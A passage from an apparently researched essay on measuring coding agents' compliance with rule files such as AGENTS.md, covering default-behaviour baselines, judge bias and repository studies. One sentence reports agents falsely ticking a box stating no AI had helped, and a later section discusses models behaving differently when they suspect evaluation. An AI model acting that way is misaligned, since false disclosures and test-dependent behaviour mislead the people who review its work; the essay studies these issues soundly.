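In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following a user's instructions over 50-turn conversations. They took the instructions from real conversations and removed those that models satisfy anyway, such as answering in proper English. To test each instruction, they collected responses to 100 tasks without it, and kept it only if each of three judges found that at least 70 percent of the responses broke it. The baseline, meaning the share of responses that satisfy an instruction without being given it, can therefore still be as high as 30 percent. The responses came from four small models, only two of which are among the 11 models scored in the benchmark. A larger model could have a much higher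 baseline, and readers couldn't tell from its score.

Default compliance can be high before such a filter is applied. In *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), Sharma, Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini write articles from a short task description, then checked them against long lists of requirements that weren't in the prompt. The articles met about 20 to 30 percent of the requirements drawn from a single reference article, and 50 to 60 percent of the more general ones drawn from what two similar articles had in common. Llama-3 8B met 57.9 percent of the general requirements in news articles when its prompt included them. GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, scored about as well without them, although different graders may have produced the two figures.

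Sharma and colleagues then used harder requirements in place of those the blind articles had met, and GPT-5 Mini's score on the general requirements fell from 95.1 to 78.2 percent. As with AP-Acc, the drop can't be attributed to default behaviour alone, because the new requirements were deliberately harder.

*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels formatting instructions separately for each model. It first recorded how each model formatted its answer when no format was specified. A ban on bullet lists was then labelled as opposing the model's default if that answer contained a bullet list, and as aligned with it otherwise. This method is much closer to a real baseline than a vote among nine other builds.

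Qwen3.6-27B met 86.8 percent of the opposed requirements and 91.3 percent of the aligned ones when it received them one at a time, and 84.1 and 87.3 percent when it received three at once. These gaps of 4.5 and 3.3 points are far below the 12-point gap in Harness-IF, which fits the suspicion that part of the 12 comes from something other than the defaults. But the result covers only one model giving single text answers, and changing a bullet list is probably easier than changing a way of working. Gao and colleagues had also discarded the instructions that were easiest for models, which may have removed many aligned ones. The aligned requirements that remained often include details missing from the first answer, such as a certain number of headings, so the first answer didn't necessarily satisfy them.

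They recorded only one free answer per question. If a model uses bullet lists in 60 percent of its answers, the label for a ban on bullet lists depends on chance, and 40 percent of new answers would satisfy the ban anyway. Even a label from the right model therefore doesn't show how often that model satisfies a rule by default.

### Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting the compliance that would have occurred without a rule lets a benchmark keep every rule, whatever its baseline. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that takes this approach with Claude Code. It writes new rules and skills from a developer's repeated corrections, runs the agent several times with and without each addition, and keeps the addition only if it helps.

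One set of files that the tool had built with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised that model's pass rate on tasks with house conventions by 66.7 points. The same files raised Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate by 5.6 points, with a 95 percent interval (−2.8 to 13.9) that includes zero. Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions. A benchmark that labelled these rules as against-prior for both models would have described Haiku well but Sonnet badly, and it would have credited Sonnet with following rules that it mostly followed without being told.

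For Harness-IF, a no-instruction baseline for each model would separate the part of Acc that is default behaviour from the part that the rules added. It would also remove some of the judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of outputs that satisfy a rule and, wrongly, 20 percent of those that don't. If true compliance is 30 percent without the rule and 80 percent with it, the judge reports 41 and 76 percent. Subtracting one from the other cancels the leniency that inflated the first figure. The measured effect is still too small, at 35 points instead of 50, but a rule with no effect would correctly come out at zero. The judge would have to grade outputs without knowing whether the model had been given the rule. Comparing against-prior rules with other rules may not cancel the bias, because the judge may be more lenient on one kind than on the other.

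The number of runs needed depends on what the baseline leaves out. Removing one rule at a time, with everything else in place, would take a separate run for each of the 3,342 combinations of item, round and rule on each of the 12 models. That is 40,104 runs, almost 19 times as many as the main panel.

Removing all the rules from an item at once gives a baseline for every rule in it. Matching the original panel would take 2,160 more runs. This measures the effect of each rule together with the rest of its pack, which is less precise but good enough for dividing up an average score. Some rules would have no opportunity to apply, for example if an agent never creates the document that a rule is about.

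Three runs per item are too few to judge individual rules. If a model breaks a rule in all three, the Wilson interval for its baseline compliance rate still extends to 56 percent. Getting the upper limit below 20 percent would take 16 runs, with the model breaking the rule in every one, or 11,520 runs for the whole panel. Repeated runs are hard to avoid, because Giampieri measured the same set of files twice and found a difference of 3.3 points.

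Estimating how much of each model's overall score is default behaviour would take far fewer runs. One run per item without rules, 720 in all, would produce around 1,100 verdicts per model. If the average baseline varied between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for each model would be about 2 points. Five of the models were already in the probe, so a first estimate for them may need no new runs if the individual results are still available.

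## Do results from artificial rules apply to the rules teams write?

Someone could accept the results for the `# @tracked` marker and still doubt that they apply to a working AGENTS.md. The marker takes one line and no thought, has no effect on the program, and is easy for a parser to detect. To follow a real rule such as "keep business logic out of request handlers", the agent has to decide what counts as business logic and arrange the code accordingly. An agent that writes the marker reliably may still do this badly. Many other real rules, such as the one about snake_case, describe what the agent would have done anyway, so success with the marker doesn't show whether those rules change its behavior.

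McMillan concedes much of this, calling the marker an "easily-detectable proxy" and leaving open whether its compliance rate carries over to other instructions. Agents can also break those by misunderstanding them, losing track of several steps or misjudging a condition. Tsuchida and colleagues point out that the marker rule applies to every change in a session, as real rules like "do not edit generated files" do. The comparison is fair, but applying the rule to every change doesn't make the marker any harder to write.

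The marker is unusual simply because it can be checked. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from real rule files. A language model judged that 44 percent were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave evidence in the finished files if followed. A researcher who checked a sample by hand found that only 28 percent met all three criteria. "Run the linter" fails the third because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

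### What an artificial rule can measure

A marker study measures whether text in a rule file can change what an agent does. It does not measure how often the rules teams write require something an agent would not already do, so that needs a separate estimate.

In the conversion model, a rule adds (1 − p₀) × f to compliance, and a file's average effect is the mean of this product over its rules. A marker study estimates f for one easy rule but doesn't measure p₀ for the others. Suppose f is 0.68 for every rule in two files, and that aligned rules have 5 points of headroom while the rest have 90. The average gain is 38 points for a file in which 40 percent of the rules are aligned and 15 points for one in which 80 percent are, but the marker result would be the same for both.

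Estimates of the share of rules that match the model's default are rough. More than a third of the rules that Huang and colleagues labelled by experiment did. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* found that the rule files of 62 out of 100 popular repositories restated rules that linters or formatters already check. This is a share of files, so a file with one such line counts as much as a file with fifty. The model also wouldn't necessarily follow a rule by default just because tools enforce it.

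The value of f also varies between real rules. Yang and colleagues found that quoting projects' own rules raised disclosure in most of the agents they tested but hardly affected refusal. They conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions to undo it. If so, the marker is a better guide to rules that add something than to bans. But a rule that requires running a check also adds something, and quoting it barely changed behaviour, even in agents with plenty of headroom. Their explanation fits the results after direct feedback much better than the results from a line in a file.

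Agents can also break some real rules in ways that aren't possible with a marker. In some of Yang and colleagues' runs, the agent ticked a box falsely stating that no AI had helped.

Other real rules are closer to the artificial ones than the objection suggests. Kearns (2026) gives the example of Kubo, a file-sharing program written in Go, in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the format. Kubo's rule file requires agents to build the program with `make build` instead of the usual `go build`, because the project's own command supplies settings the program needs. An experienced Go developer could easily get this wrong. The rule has a clear engineering purpose, takes no judgement to follow and presumably has a low baseline, so tests with counter-conventional rules should be a reasonable guide to it.

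Researchers can also start from realistic rules and look for the ones that agents don't already follow consistently. *ANCHOR* (2026) generates constraints for coding tasks from a list of 78 types found in real exchanges between developers and agents. Five engineers audited the constraints in 50 of its tasks and rated 96 percent of them realistic. In paired runs with and without the constraints, the rate of task completion differed by only 0.7 points on average. Applying the benchmark's compliance checkers to the runs without constraints would give a no-instruction baseline for every rule.

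### Compliance in real repositories

Voria and colleagues measured what agents did with real rules in real projects. They collected 621 distinct versions of rule files from projects that use Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. They then matched 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories to the version of the file in force at the time.

To check so many rules, they had a code model write ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of test examples for each rule. They accepted a script if it passed at least two of the tests and another script largely agreed with it. They then ran it on every commit that changed a file of the relevant type.

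| Stage | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidates extracted from the rule files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and checkable from the files | 6,552 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

The average compliance rate for the 2,053 rules was 59.8 percent, but few rules had a rate close to that. Agents satisfied 1,116 of the rules (54.4 percent) in every relevant commit and 766 (37.3 percent) in none. The other 171 (8.3 percent) fell in between.

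Some of this split arises because many rules had few relevant commits. The median rule had three, and 540 rules had just one, which can only produce a rate of 0 or 100 percent. But 86 percent of the 819 rules with at least five commits were also all-or-nothing. If every rule had the same 60 percent chance of being followed in each commit, independently of other commits, that share would be at most 9 percent. Something about each rule, or how the scripts checked it, must therefore have stayed the same across commits.

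The scripts themselves are one candidate. A researcher inspected 94 of them and found that 67 (71 percent) correctly implemented their rule. The most common error was to treat an example from the rule file, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement, which would make the script fail commit after commit. Scripts could also be too lenient, and 62 percent of the accepted ones passed a commit that contained nothing relevant to the rule. The filter on file types excludes many of these cases, but a rule about web endpoints might still count as satisfied whenever an agent edits any Python file. The scripts also read whole files, so code that predates the agent's edits could determine the result. Requiring more commits per rule doesn't remove these errors, because a faulty script tends to give the same wrong result every time.

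Some of Voria and colleagues' scripts are too lenient, which raises apparent compliance, and others are too strict, which lowers it. They describe their non-compliance figure as a minimum because of the lenient scripts, but acknowledge elsewhere that they can't calculate the net bias.

The larger problem is that the study has no runs without the rules. Voria and colleagues list this as the first threat to their conclusions and argue that selecting explicit, concrete instructions favours project-specific rules over generic advice. That is only a partial defence, because one of their own examples, a rule requiring camelCase for method names, meets all their criteria and is aligned in any ordinary Java or TypeScript project. The 1,116 rules that agents always satisfied could be mostly aligned rules, mostly rules that changed what the agents did, or any mixture of the two.

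The rules that agents never satisfied are easier to interpret. If agents never comply when given a rule, the rule didn't raise compliance, whatever the baseline. Where the scripts are right, the text of these rules did fail, but not necessarily completely, because each script passes or fails a whole commit. An agent that put the `# @tracked` marker in two thirds of its functions would fail nearly every large commit, so the rule could easily be counted as never followed.

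Agents satisfied rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing (63.6 versus 49.2 percent). This was the only difference between categories that remained when Voria and colleagues excluded rules with few commits. This difference fits the idea that agents' default behavior covers code style better than testing habits, but testing rules may instead be harder to follow or check.

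### Comparing commits before and after a rule

A follow-up study could use this data to separate aligned rules, which match what the agent already does, from effective ones, which change what it does. Voria and colleagues have successive versions of many rule files, so a researcher could find the version in which a rule first appears and run the rule's script on the agent's earlier commits as well. If those commits already satisfied the rule, it was probably aligned. If compliance jumped from near zero when the rule was added, the rule's text is a plausible cause.

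Comparison projects would help separate the rule's effect from general trends. In a difference-in-differences design, the researcher takes the change in projects that added the rule and subtracts the change in similar projects that didn't. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used this design to study how the coding tool Cursor affects software projects, and also calculated placebo effects for the months before each project adopted it. For a rule, a placebo effect well above zero would mean that compliance had begun to rise before anyone wrote the rule. The study also found that the gain in development speed was significant only in the first two months, which is a good reason to track compliance with a rule for longer than a few weeks.

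The choice of when to add a rule creates a bias that is harder to remove. Anthropic advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Suppose an agent follows a convention in 80 percent of commits, and a team writes the rule after seeing two violations in five commits. Compliance will then tend to return from 60 percent to 80 through regression to the mean, even if the rule has no effect. In a naive before-and-after comparison, the rule would appear to have raised compliance by 20 points.

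This problem doesn't arise when a team deletes rules for some other reason. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* describes a project whose maintainers cut its rule file from 598 lines to 149 because the file was too long. Comparing commits from before and after such a cut would test many rules at once, although the maintainers presumably kept the lines they thought most useful.

Other things often change when a team adds a rule. The team may convert its old code, switch on a linter or upgrade the model in the same week, and reviewers who have read the rule may enforce it themselves. The commits may also change in size or kind. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) shows how such differences can mislead. In code changes proposed by agents, an apparent link between a co-author label and acceptance disappeared after accounting for the number of commits in each proposal. With a median of three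 relevant commits per rule, a before-and-after study could estimate only an average effect over many rules and would provide little evidence about any single one.

### Could an odd rule look like a test?

Language models sometimes behave differently when a prompt suggests that someone is evaluating them. If a rule that requires a pointless marker has that effect, compliance with it will overstate compliance with ordinary rules. No published study appears to have tested whether coding agents treat odd rules as a sign of evaluation.

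The nearest evidence is indirect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with moderate accuracy. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that a strange line in a rule file would produce the same difference.

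*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) placed short notes before prompts to four models. A note announcing a scored safety evaluation changed behaviour about three and a half times as much on harmful prompts as on benign ones. A note stating only that the provider logs responses had almost no effect on benign prompts. That is mildly reassuring about McMillan's marker, which he told agents an audit system required. The audit reason also had mixed effects in Tsuchida and colleagues' tests, which is somewhat reassuring too, because a general tendency to behave better under observation should have raised compliance more consistently.

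A researcher could test this directly with fairly little effort by placing the marker in an ordinary project and in one that looks like a benchmark. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) made a similar comparison between evaluation-style and production-style wording in one open-weight model. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) lists remarks such as "this request seems unusual" among the signs of evaluation awareness, but searching transcripts for them would help less because McMillan's agents mentioned the marker instruction in only about a tenth of sessions.

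### Deciding which lines to cut

Current advice to developers favours rules that an agent wouldn't follow without being told. For a file that Claude Code has drafted, Anthropic's documentation recommends adding "instructions Claude wouldn't discover on its own". Kearns advises recording "the exceptions and boundaries", such as which files a program generates and which package may import from which. His general test for an instruction is to "ask whether knowing it would change what the agent does". He would leave out "Use meaningful variable names" and move formatting rules into the formatter's settings.

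A team can answer Kearns's question by running the agent without the line, but it needs more than a handful of runs. If the agent satisfies the rule in all 10 runs, the lower end of Wilson's interval is still only 72 percent, so adding the line could raise compliance by up to 28 percentage points.

Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command lists instructions in a rule file that may have been written for older models. The model finds them by reading the file, so a team would still need to run the agent without a given line to learn whether that line makes a difference.

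### Reasons to keep an aligned rule

A rule that is redundant for one agent may not be for another. Tsuchida and colleagues note that developers on the same project often use different models and harnesses with one shared file. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a rule about running checks was nearly redundant for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.3-Codex, although quoting the rule hardly helped that model either. An agent's defaults can also change when its model is updated, so a rule may become useful again without anyone editing it.

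Rare violations can justify a rule whose effect is too small to measure. Suppose an agent avoids logging customer data at 99.5 percent of 2,000 opportunities a year, which leaves 10 leaks. A rule that halves the leaks prevents five, but it raises compliance by only 0.25 percentage points, and a team would need about 9,400 runs per group to detect that. It makes more sense to weigh the harm of five leaks against the drawbacks of adding one rule. If even one leak is unacceptable, the team also needs a hook to block the action, and the agent can then learn from the rule why the harness blocked it.

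People also read rule files. One reason Anthropic gives for adding an instruction is that a new teammate would need it, and OpenAI's automated code review uses AGENTS.md to look for faults in finished work. Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives the text, so notes meant only for people needn't take up any of the prompt. Rules for one part of a project can go in separate files that load only when the agent works there.

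Keeping an aligned rule carries a risk. If the project later changes its convention, the rule contradicts the new code, and Xu and Wu found that agents usually follow the instruction file in such conflicts. So a team that keeps redundant rules has to update them along with the code.

A small average effect is a weak reason to delete a rule, because the rule can still have a large effect on a few tasks. If a rule raises compliance from 20 to 90 percent on 2 tasks out of 100 and does nothing on the other 98, its average effect is 1.4 percentage points. Those two tasks might be the only ones in an old payments folder where all the nearby code breaks the convention.
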